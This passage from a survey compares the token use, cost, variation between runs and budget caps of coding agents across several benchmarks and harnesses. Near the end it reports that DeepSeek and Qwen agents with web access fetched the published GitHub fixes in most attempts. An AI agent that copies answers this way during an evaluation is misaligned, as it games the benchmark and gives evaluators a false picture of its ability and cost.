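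DeepSeek-V3 made 43 times as many calls as Gemini but used only 1.4 times as much credit, mainly because its tokens are much cheaper. If inference credit is proportional to price, DeepSeek-V3's tokens would have used 2.5 to 4.9 million credits at Gemini's prices, or 7 to 13 times Gemini's total.

The two DeepSeek models had the same prices and used similar amounts of credit per call. DeepSeek-V3 used almost eight times as much credit as DeepSeek-V3.1, mostly because it made almost seven times as many calls.

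GLM-4.5's low credit total may also be largely due to its lower prices. At GPT-5-Codex's prices, GLM-4.5's tokens would have come to between 16,000 and 35,000 credits. GPT-5-Codex used 27,000, so either model may have processed fewer tokens than the other.

The number of submissions depends on how an agent divides its calls between actions. Kimi K2 submitted on about every second call and Qwen on every seventh. Qwen used its other 42 calls for actions such as viewing the problem, testing code or buying hints, which fits its heavy spending on hints in the full contests.

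### The same test in four contests

Each row above is a single run that Zhou and colleagues call "representative", without explaining how they chose it. Gemini's figures are identical to those from the separate study in which it attempted 48 problems one at a time. In that study, it used fewer credits on both of the other Bronze problems from December than on the qualification problem, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the easiest of the three. One of the other two took 102,214 credits.

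Results from the other contests show how unstable some of the differences are.

| Model | December | January | February | US Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 26,986 | 177,127 | 19,739 | 37,583 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 373,173 | 472,262 | 104,275 | 137,433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57,405 | Failed | 57,486 | 813,746 |
| GLM-4.5 | 7,725 | 245,624 | 7,474 | 245,624 |
| Qwen3-235B | 495,102 | 99,574 | 122,844 | 308,213 |
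| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69,514 | 497,429 | 14,048 | 1,153,921 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 536,880 | Not listed | 6,918 | 239,910 |
| Kimi K2 | 449,065 | 2,605,011 | 213,684 | 1,366,068 |

DeepSeek-V3 used the most credit of any model in December and the least in February. With one run per problem, we can't tell how much of that change comes from the problems and how much from chance.

The gap between the two leading models is more consistent. In all four contests, Gemini used 2.7 to 14 times as much credit as GPT-5-Codex but never made more calls.

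The January results are harder to compare because an agent could qualify by solving any of three Bronze problems. Zhou and colleagues list a run in which Gemini used 472,262 credits, although it had solved another of the three using 153,411, about a third as many.

Claude Sonnet 4 failed all three problems in January. Each of its runs ended just above 10 million credits, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues set a limit there. The runs made 168, 227 and 508 calls, so the same number of credits can cover three times as many calls, even for one model at one price.

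The paper also probably contains a copying error. It lists 245,624 credits, 29 calls and 5 submissions for GLM-4.5 in both January and the US Open. Two runs on different problems would almost never use exactly the same number of credits, and the paper gives no way to tell which entry is correct.

### Eight models on 500 repository bugs

Bai and colleagues provide much stronger evidence because they ran eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, 16,000 runs in total. Every run used the same open-source harness, OpenHands. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B.

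Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. A moderate difference in the number of calls can produce a gap this large. In the earlier example of a 40-call run, 20 more calls would add about 1.6 million input tokens.

Bai and colleagues write that models that used more tokens were generally more accurate. However, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 achieved strong accuracy with few tokens, and Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy. With only eight models, such large exceptions leave little support for a general rule.

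A model can also use fewer tokens because it solves fewer tasks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presents a benchmark of changes to open-source repositories, reports that GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens than Claude Opus 4.8. But on the hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Opus 13.4%. A reader can't tell from these averages alone whether GPT-5.5 worked more efficiently or stopped sooner without a solution.

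Bai and colleagues compared token use on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved and the 100 that all eight failed. The models' order by token use stayed the same in both groups, so differences in which tasks they solved can't explain the ranking.

The paper concludes that token efficiency is inherent to the model. But every run used OpenHands, so the experiment only supports a conclusion about how efficiently the models work with OpenHands. A model that uses its tools inefficiently might do better with another set.

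The models differed more on the tasks they all failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used under 500,000 more tokens on these tasks than on the ones every model solved, whereas Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task and stop.

Faulty tasks may have caused some of the 100 failures, since OpenAI's audit found many in the same benchmark. An agent doesn't see the hidden tests, so it may have no way to detect that further work is pointless. This could explain why token use rose on failed tasks, but not why it rose so much more for Kimi-K2.

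### Repeated work on the same files

To find out what the extra tokens were for, Bai and colleagues counted how often each agent viewed and edited files on the 230 tasks that every model solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 viewed and edited files less often than Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2, and returned to the same file less often. About half of the other three models' file views and edits were repeats.

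Part of the gap in token counts could come from differences in how the models' tokenizers split text. Tokenizers don't affect the number of file actions, so a gap there shows that the agents worked differently.

Repeated views can become expensive, because every later call reads the second copy of the file as well as the first.

An agent may have good reason to repeat an action, such as viewing a file again after changing it or editing it again after a test fails. Bai and colleagues call the repeats they counted potentially redundant, but their counts don't show how many the agents could have avoided. To measure directly how many tokens unnecessary repeats use, researchers would have to prevent them and see whether token use fell without a loss of accuracy.

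### Human difficulty ratings

If human ratings predicted token use well, an evaluator could use them to adjust comparisons between models that worked on different tasks. The ratings in SWE-bench Verified are experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues grouped these estimates into less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and more than an hour.

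Harder problems took more tokens on average, but the relationship was weak. The Kendall correlation between difficulty ratings and token use was 0.32. This measure compares how two rankings order each pair of tasks. It equals 1 when the rankings agree on every pair and is close to 0 when they are unrelated.

Token use overlapped between the groups. Of the problems rated at less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at more than an hour. Of the problems rated at more than an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at less than 15 minutes.

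A developer who knows a project might quickly fix a bug that requires an agent to search many files, while an agent might recognise a standard solution to a problem that would take a person hours. The difficulty ratings therefore can't replace a comparison of models on the same tasks, especially since token use varies so much across the 500 problems. The problem that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, which is several times the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.

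Asking the models to predict their own usage didn't work much better. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect a problem and estimate its token use without fixing the bug. The best correlation with actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, and all eight models tended to underestimate.

The cost of making these estimates also varied between models. An estimate cost more than twice as much as the repair with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, about a third as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much with GPT-5.2.

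### Current models on the Coding Agent Index

The models in those two studies are no longer the strongest available. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* gives figures for newer ones from November 2026. Its index combines 322 tasks from three benchmarks, which cover changes to open-source repositories, work at the command line and questions about code. Each agent makes three attempts at every task.

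The table shows selected models at their highest effort setting.

| Harness | Model | Index score | Cost per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 | 15.9 million |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.2 | 56 | $44.22 | 24.0 million |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | $11.40 | 26.4 million |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.3-Flash | 39 | $0.58 | 14.8 million |
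| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 30 | $2.25 | 12.4 million |
| Codex | GPT-6.2 Astra | 53 | $5.12 | 4.67 million |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $7.63 | 3.47 million |
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $1.51 | 4.33 million |
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Terra | 49 | $1.53 | 14.4 million |

Models rank differently by token use than by cost, even within one harness. In Claude Code, Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 had the same score and used similar numbers of tokens, but Fable cost almost four times as much. In Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra cost almost the same, although Terra used over three times as many tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra used 35% more tokens than GPT-6 Astra but cost 33% less.

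A new version of a model can cost less to use without working differently. In a benchmark from the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved 57 of 63 runs for $146 in total, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 58 for $75. Much of the saving probably comes from Fable 5.1's lower price for cache reads.

Claude Opus 5 also solved 58 of the 63 runs but cost $120, so Fable 5.1 achieved the same result for 38% less.

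### Three times the cost

Artificial Analysis' main side-by-side comparison pairs Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, at its second-highest effort setting, with GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, at its highest. Fable scores 58 to Astra's 53 and costs three times as much per task.

The same three factors as in the USACOArena example account for this gap.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
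| Turns per task | 94.7 | 51 | 1.86 |
| Tokens per turn | 103,000 | 92,000 | 1.12 |
| Cost per million tokens | $1.59 | $1.10 | 1.45 |
| Cost per task | $15.47 | $5.12 | 3.02 |

The fourth ratio is the product of the first three. The largest factor is the number of turns, followed by the average cost of a token. A turn here is probably a single LLM call, because under Codex's own definition a task would normally have one turn.

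The average cost of a token reflects each model's mix of token types as well as its list prices.

The comparison depends heavily on the effort setting. Each cell below gives the index score, cost per task and tokens per task.

| Effort | Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 48, $2.49, 1.64 million | 36, $0.70, 0.55 million |
| Medium | 53, $2.89, 1.90 million | 49, $1.20, 1.02 million |
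| High | 58, $7.51, 5.12 million | 52, $2.37, 2.26 million |
| Extra high | 58, $15.47, 9.75 million | 53, $3.20, 3.09 million |
| Max | 56, $44.22, 24.0 million | 53, $5.12, 4.67 million |

Fable costs 18 times as much at max effort as at low effort. At max, it costs almost six times as much as at high and scores two points lower. That difference could be chance, but the table shows no benefit from the extra spending.

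Fable on medium and Astra on extra high both score 53, but Fable costs slightly less and uses 39% fewer tokens. The main comparison could therefore give the wrong impression that Fable always costs much more for the same quality of work. Comparing models at settings with the same name doesn't make the comparison fair, because each company decides how much its own models reason at each level.

Artificial Analysis calculates a model's cost from the token counts of a run and a live measurement of the model's typical cache hit rate, the share of input that comes from the cache. The listed cost can therefore change without a new run.

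In the Fable rows, if Fable refuses a task on safety grounds, the harness can switch to another model to finish the attempt. Part of the work and cost in these rows may therefore come from a different model.

Scores from different months aren't comparable, because the tasks change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra at max effort scored 62 and cost $7.09 per task. By November, Artificial Analysis had replaced one of the three benchmarks and revised the others, and the same model scored 53 and cost $7.63 per task.

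Any comparison between Fable and Astra also compares two harnesses, and the harness can make a large difference. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 39 in Claude Code but only 28 in Codex. The index is better evidence about models when the rows being compared use the same harness.

### Scientific software

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 119 repairs to scientific software, using several harnesses. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved the most tasks (47.9%), followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code (42.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex (40.3%).

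In the same harness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used more input tokens than Opus 5 and solved seven fewer tasks. Comparing Opus with GPT-5.6 Sol is less informative about the models, because Sol ran in a different harness, Codex, which could partly explain its shorter outputs.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that the gap between two models can depend on the task description. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 91 tasks, each in two versions. One version included scientific background, such as equations, expected properties or suggestions for the repair, and the other left it out.

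| | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average input tokens without background | 3.86 million | 4.84 million |
| Average input tokens with background | 3.70 million | 7.40 million |
| Average output tokens without background | 43,750 | 128,430 |
| Average output tokens with background | 40,250 | 159,260 |
| Tasks solved without background | 33 | 15 |
| Tasks solved with background | 29 | 21 |

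DeepSeek read 25% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol without the background and twice as many with it. The extra text can't directly explain the larger gap, since both models received the same information and GPT-5.6 Sol's input fell slightly.

DeepSeek may have used the information to investigate more possibilities, which would also be consistent with its solving six more tasks. But each model attempted each task only once per version, so some of the change could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at a higher effort setting than DeepSeek. The experiment is stronger evidence that changing the prompt can change token ratios than that DeepSeek generally needs twice as much input.

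### Eight models in one harness

*CWE-bench*, the test of finding and fixing security flaws, allows a cleaner comparison of current models. Of the 11 models that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested, eight ran in the same harness, OpenCode. All used high reasoning effort and had up to one hour per attempt.

| Model in OpenCode | Attempts passed | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | $2.73 |
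| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | 54.7% | $2.97 |
| Hy4 Preview | 47.3% | $0.43 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 45.6% | $0.37 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 45.4% | $2.06 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.3% | $0.96 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | $0.58 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed more attempts than Grok 4.7 and cost about one-seventieth as much. Muse Wonder's pass rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's, but each attempt cost almost 70 times as much.

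Mistral Large 4, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro had almost the same success rate, yet Qwen's average cost was 5.6 times Mistral's. Part of that gap could come from the accounting, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues took Qwen's cost from the harness but calculated Mistral's and Kimi's from token counts and list prices. Mistral and Kimi are easier to compare, and Kimi cost 2.6 times as much as Mistral.

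Safety refusals could also lower average resource use. If a provider declines a request, the attempt counts as a failure but may use very few tokens. A model with many refusals would then appear to need few tokens and to be weak at the tasks.

The three models not run in OpenCode each used a different harness. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of its attempts in Claude Code at $1.85 per attempt. Gemini 4 Argon passed 65.0% in Google's Antigravity at $3.70, and GPT-6 Astra passed 64.2% in Codex at $3.87. A buyer can use these figures to choose among complete products, but can't tell from them how much of Claude's lower cost comes from the model.

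A cost table can't show whether a model was cheap because its price per token was low or because it used few tokens. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released the token counts and costs of all 4,400 attempts at the 100 public tasks, so other researchers can separate the two causes.

### Fewer turns at a higher cost

Few current leaderboards list steps as well as cost. According to Epoch AI, CursorBench reports cost, tokens and steps for each model on tasks from real sessions in the code editor Cursor.

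*The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (Lin, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for document processing. It tested nine models on clinical trial plans with a median length of 122 pages. The agents could write and run code, but their job was to extract information. One task was to reproduce the tables that show which medical tests take place at which visits.

The score below is F1, which falls when an agent misses entries or adds incorrect ones.

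| Harness | Model | Turns per run | Cost per run | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.7 | $4.49 | 54.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.2 | $4.12 | 81.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 44.7 | $2.93 | 86.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.4 | $2.44 | 74.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.5 | $0.85 | 83.7% |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 16.0 | $2.13 | 86.8% |

Among the four Claude models, the ones that took more turns cost less. Opus 4.6 took the fewest turns but cost the most and had the lowest score. Each of its turns cost about 23 cents, compared with 7 cents for Opus 5 and 4 cents for Sonnet 5. Of the two models in Codex, GPT-6 Astra also took fewer turns but cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

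On an easier task, extracting the rules for who can join a trial, seven of the nine models scored within 1.4 percentage points of each other. Their costs still ranged from $0.40 to $1.35 per run. Sonnet 5 was the cheapest of the seven, although it took more turns than any of the others.

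## Variation between runs and the effect of budget limits

A cost gap between two models is hard to interpret without knowing how much the cost varies when one model repeats the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem, and on average the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem.

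Both figures can be true because the first is an average over many groups of runs and the second is the largest gap in the whole study. There were 4,000 groups of four runs, one for each combination of eight models and 500 problems. If the ratio were 1.7 in 99 groups and 30 in one, the average over those hundred groups would be about 2.0. The paper describes the 30-fold gap only as a difference between runs on the same task, so the two runs may have used different models.

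### The ratio grows with the number of runs

Repeating a task more times tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest token use, because each extra run may use unusually many or few tokens. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code ten times on each of 33 tasks, in both a clean and a messy version of the same codebase. Within a group of ten identical runs, the highest input-token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. The ratio was above two in 72% of the groups. In the most extreme case, ten runs of one task on the clean version of ckan, a data-portal program, used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million tokens.

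The geometric standard deviation is easier to compare between studies because it does not systematically grow with the number of runs. To calculate it, an evaluator takes the logarithm of each run's cost, finds the standard deviation, and converts the result back to a factor. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) measured it in 2,700 runs of Kimi K3, which covered five tasks, 12 versions of each task description and three effort settings, with 15 repeats of each combination. The median was 1.34. If a run typically costs $1, about two-thirds of its repeats should cost between $0.75 and $1.34.

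Assuming that the logarithms follow a bell curve, a factor of 1.34 leads to these typical ratios between the most and least expensive run:

| Number of runs | Typical ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 2.8 |

The twofold gap over four runs and the 2.5-fold gap over ten could therefore reflect about the same amount of variation, although the two studies used different models, harnesses and tasks. But this much variation would almost never produce a 30-fold gap, even in 4,000 groups. A gap that large needs another cause, such as an unusually unstable task, a run that stopped almost at once, or a difference between models.

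Smékal also found that the spread in dollars rose almost in proportion to the average cost. Cutting a full task description down to a short user story raised the average cost by 29.7%, but no version of the description measurably changed the spread relative to the average. Smékal concludes that the only way to make spending more predictable is to reduce it. That would reduce the uncertainty in dollars, but the uncertainty as a percentage of the bill would stay about the same.

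*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that success rates varied between repeats even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. The standard deviation was above 1.5 percentage points. The service that ran Kimi K3 for Smékal accepted a fixed random seed but did not return the same output each time.

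The cost of a run depends on how much of its input comes from the cache, as well as on the number of tokens. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Three identical runs of the Hermes agent cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09, with 74%, 89% and 56% of their input, respectively, coming from the cache. The most expensive run had the lowest share of cached input, but the cheapest didn't have the highest, so the number of tokens must have varied too. Across 25 combinations of agent and model, the most expensive of three runs cost a median of 2.2 times as much as the cheapest.

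Some kinds of work have more predictable costs. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) had agents review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. It split the cost variation that its statistical model left unexplained into lasting differences between pull requests and chance differences between runs. The estimated share from lasting differences was above 94% for two language models and 69.5% for a third. Averaging three runs would raise the third model's share to about 87%. But the share can be high even when repeat runs differ in cost by 30%, if some pull requests cost 50 times as much as others.

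### Do expensive runs succeed more often?

Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost and compared their success rates. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy declined at the highest token counts.

This doesn't show that a larger budget is useless, because the researchers did not choose how much each run used. An agent that misreads the bug early on may make many more calls because it is failing, and a run that used very little may have stopped too early. Gao and Peng set the turn limits in their runs, so their results are better evidence about budgets. Most of those limits lowered the number of solved tasks.

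Agarwal and colleagues summarise other studies in which failed attempts used more resources than successful ones, partly because agents retried the same steps. They also note that a successful run can waste resources if the agent keeps generating text after it has a passing solution.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the opposite on the flight-delay task. Among repeated runs of the same agent and model, those that used more processor time tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. They measured the computing time of the agent's programs, not its tokens, so the finding doesn't directly contradict Bai and colleagues. The tasks also reward extra work differently, because heavier training can keep improving a prediction program, while a bug fix can't score any higher once it passes all the tests.

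### Predicting the cost of a run

When Bai and colleagues had models predict their own token use, the best correlation with actual use was only 0.39. Input tokens were harder to predict than output tokens for every model except Kimi K2, probably because input depends on how many calls the agent makes and how much text its tools return.

The prompt for this test contained a worked example with an estimate of 1.27 million tokens, which might have led the models to guess too low, so the researchers repeated the test without it. Most models failed to follow the instructions, so only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave usable results. These two underestimated by even more than before, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example had therefore improved the estimates rather than making them too low.

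Running the task once gives a much better prediction of its cost. Smékal used four tasks to learn how cost changes with the description and the effort setting, then predicted the cost of a fifth task by adding a single run of it at low effort, which cost about $0.11.

| Trial runs on the new task | Median error | Correlation with individual runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 161% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.72 |
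| 10 | 25% | – |

Even with one trial run, a developer would have to budget 1.9 times the predicted cost to cover 90% of the settings. The trial run may also solve the task and make the prediction unnecessary, since agents solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time. The method is more useful for work that an agent repeats than for a single bug.

A forecast made during a run can take into account what the agent has already used. *TokenCast* (2026) makes such forecasts at four points and gives a range instead of a single number. Its ranges scored better than the models' own on a measure that penalizes both wide ranges and results that fall outside them. They were also wider, which suggests that the models were too confident. However, *TokenCast* adjusted only its own ranges using data from other runs, so the comparison favors its method.

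### Identical agents in USACOArena

Zhou and colleagues ran nine matches between two identical Gemini 2.5 Pro agents. The 18 results varied widely in score and credit used, and few matches ended in a tie. Agents that used more credit did not consistently score higher.

When Gemini attempted 48 problems one at a time, it used an average of 1.3 million credits on each problem it solved and 10.1 million on each problem it failed. Attempting one problem it couldn't solve could therefore use about half the contest's limit of 20 million credits without earning a point. By contrast, Gemini used fewer than 800,000 credits in total on the three Bronze problems from December, which were worth three points.

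Zhou and colleagues propose a "First-Move Effect", in which an agent that solves its first problem goes on to take sensible risks, while one that fails uses up its budget and becomes too cautious. They illustrate the effect with one match but give no figure for how strongly the first result predicts the final score. The lost credit could lower the score even if the agent's strategy stayed the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers could assign the first problem at random and give back the credit an agent spent on it.

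The self-play matches are also a reason to be cautious about short contests between different models, such as GPT-5's three wins over GPT-5-Codex. If two agents are equally good and never tie, one or the other will win all three matches a quarter of the time.

### How caps distort averages

All 15 of Gemini's failed single-problem runs ended between 10.01 and 10.31 million credits, apparently at the same cap as Claude Sonnet 4's failed qualification runs. These totals are censored, meaning they show only that each problem would have taken more than 10 million credits. Gemini might have solved one problem at 11 million credits and still been failing on another at 50 million.

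Averages that include capped runs depend on the cap. For example, if an agent solves eight tasks using 1 million credits each and fails two others after running until it reaches the cap, a higher cap would raise its average credit use.

| Cap | Total credit | Average per task | Median per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 28 million | 2.8 million | 1 million |
| 20 million | 48 million | 4.8 million | 1 million |

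The agent solves the same eight tasks in the same way, but its average rises by 71%. The median doesn't change because fewer than half the runs reach the cap.

Gemini's 48 single-problem runs show the same pattern. They used an average of 4.0 million credits and a median of 1.7 million. The 15 failed runs used 78% of the total. If the cap had been 20 million and those 15 runs had still failed, the average would have been about 7.1 million and the median would not have changed.

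The cap affects the average even when failures are left out. A cap of 2 million credits would have stopped eight of the successful runs before they finished. The average for solved problems would then have fallen from 1.3 million credits to 0.6 million, although Gemini would have solved 25 problems instead of 33. This estimate assumes that Gemini would have worked the same way under the lower cap.

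Caps can also bias a comparison by stopping one group of runs more often than another. Smékal originally stopped agents after 60 turns. Agents with short task descriptions needed more turns and reached this limit more often, so the cap would have understated both their resource use and their success rate. Smékal repeated the 112 capped runs with a limit of 120 turns, and 108 of them finished successfully.

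Raising the limit was a good correction, but repeating only the capped runs can introduce a smaller bias. A repeat may happen to be shorter than the run it replaces, but short runs are not repeated and so cannot be replaced by longer ones. Continuing the stopped runs, or repeating every run in the affected settings, would avoid this. An evaluator who can do neither should at least report how many runs in each group reached the cap.

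### Does more credit raise scores?

Zhou and colleagues tested three credit limits on the February 2025 contest. The scores at 20 million credits are averages of five runs, and the others are averages of three.

| Credit limit | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| 20 million | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| 40 million | 13.0 | 4.3 |

They conclude that the best current agents are "Capability-Limited, not Budget-Limited". Gemini's scores fit this conclusion for limits above 20 million, because doubling the credit did not raise them. Below 20 million, the budget apparently did affect its scores.

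There were too few runs to rule out a useful gain from doubling the limit. Over all four contests, the standard deviation of Gemini's score was 3.9 points. If its February scores varied as much, the margin of error for the difference between 13.2 and 13.0 would be about plus or minus 5.5 points. The test could therefore have missed a gain of five points, the value of one Gold problem. The rise from 8.3 to 13.2 is also within the margin.

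GPT-5-Codex's scores are even harder to interpret. Its score was almost two-thirds lower at a higher limit, even though an agent can leave extra credits unused. It used only 4.7 million credits per contest on average, so even the lowest limit would rarely have stopped it, and its scores should have been similar at all three settings.

The unusual result is probably the 12.0 from the standard runs, which also stood out when the charges for tests and hints changed. Comparing the 10 million and 40 million limits avoids those runs. Gemini gained 4.7 points from the larger limit and GPT-5-Codex gained nothing, but neither result is reliable with only three runs per setting.

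Gemini's single-problem runs give some independent support to the idea that extra credit has little effect. Gemini solved 25 of the 48 problems within 2 million credits and 32 within 5 million, but only one more between 5 and 10 million. These runs don't show what would happen if an agent used the extra credit to restart a problem from scratch.

The conclusion also conflicts with the researchers' own view that strategy, not ability, holds GPT-5-Codex back. If that view is right, the agent is limited by how it divides its budget between problems, not by a lack of ability or credit. A better test would run each setting many more times in the same period and report the credit left at the end of each run.

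### Statistics for skewed costs

Resource use is usually skewed, because a run can't use less than zero but can use many times the typical amount. The average is still the right figure for a total budget, since multiplying it by the number of tasks gives the total, but the median better describes a typical task. A quarter of runs fall below the lower quartile, and three-quarters fall below the upper quartile. For Gemini's 48 problems, the lower quartile was about 0.4 million credits. The upper quartile was at the cap, so its value without the cap is unknown.

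Removing extreme runs makes averages more stable but can bias them. Trivedi and Schmitt dropped any run that cost more than 1.5 times the median of its group or less than half of it, which removed 9.7% of all runs. With the spread that Smékal measured, about nine in ten of the runs dropped by this rule would be expensive. Users still pay for those runs, so the filtered average would underestimate their bill.

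When two agents attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison removes much of the effect of variation between tasks. Suppose one agent uses 1, 4 and 10 million tokens on three tasks and another uses 0.8, 3.2 and 8 million. The two ranges mostly overlap, but the second agent uses 20% fewer tokens on every task. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios between the agents' token counts on each task prevents the largest task from dominating the result.

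A permutation test can show whether a paired difference is likely to be due to chance. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) used paired permutation tests to compare the quality of agents' work on eight neuroscience datasets, and the method also works for resource use. The evaluator swaps the two agents' labels within some of the tasks and recalculates the difference. With eight tasks, there are 256 ways to assign the labels. If almost none of them produces a difference as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

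A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain an average is without assuming a bell curve. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the observed runs, allowing repeats, and calculates its average. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If the conclusion is about tasks in general, the evaluator should draw tasks instead of individual runs and keep all the runs of each task together.

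The method can't make up for a lack of data. For the three Hermes runs, which cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09, the 95% interval for the average is $0.24 to $1.09. That is the full range of the observations, and a fourth run could still fall outside it.

Small samples can also put two agents in the wrong order. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. When they compared combinations that used the same model by the average quality of three runs, the worse one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. To plan a larger comparison, they use this approximation:

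runs per agent ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. For costs, both quantities can be logarithms. With Smékal's factor of 1.34, a comparison on a single task would need about this many runs:

| True cost difference | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 151 |
| 25% | 28 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 100% | 3 |

The last row is optimistic because the approximation is poor for very small samples. An average over many tasks needs fewer runs of each task, since chance differences partly cancel out. Across 660 runs, Trivedi and Schmitt found that agents used 7.1% fewer input tokens on clean code overall. On individual tasks, the difference ranged from 47% fewer tokens to 44% more, and they warn that a gap of about 10% on one task may be noise.

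## How the harness changes a model's cost

Evaluators can also use reruns as a baseline for judging a change of harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and reran every model in at least one harness.

The mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model a single command-line tool and never shortens the conversation. The Claude Code and OpenCode harnesses add file tools and long system prompts, and they compact the conversation when it grows too long. All seven models attempted the 45 tasks that human experts rated at more than an hour of work. Four also attempted most of the other tasks.

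The agents had no web access. In earlier runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those results. Copying a fix, like remembering one, can lower measured resource use.

### Success rates barely separate the harnesses

On the 45 hardest tasks, the median change of harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as the median rerun. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. The agents also edited nearly the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun.

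No harness solved the most tasks with all seven models. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than those of the other two harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode's solve rate was 14 percentage points higher than mini-SWE-agent's.

OpenCode's weak result with Qwen may be due to how it handles long replies. When a reply reaches the length limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Reaching the limit ended 34 OpenCode attempts, 33 of which failed. Most stopped after about 11 steps with no change to the code, so they lowered OpenCode's average resource use as well as its success rate. With a higher limit on the affected tasks, successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the gain could be due to chance.

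Harnesses may still affect success despite the equal 13% figures, because a test with only 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time. On the larger task set, eight of the 12 comparisons ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

These are also bug repairs, where the harness may matter less than in more open-ended work. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode with ten models on three kinds of task. It found that a complex harness helped strong models less on bug repair, but could help them more when they had to write a whole repository.

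### The most expensive harness depends on the model

Liu and Han calculated costs from each attempt's tokens at the provider's list price, with a separate rate for cached input. The table shows the average cost per attempt on the 45 hardest tasks. Where there are two values, the second is from a rerun.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
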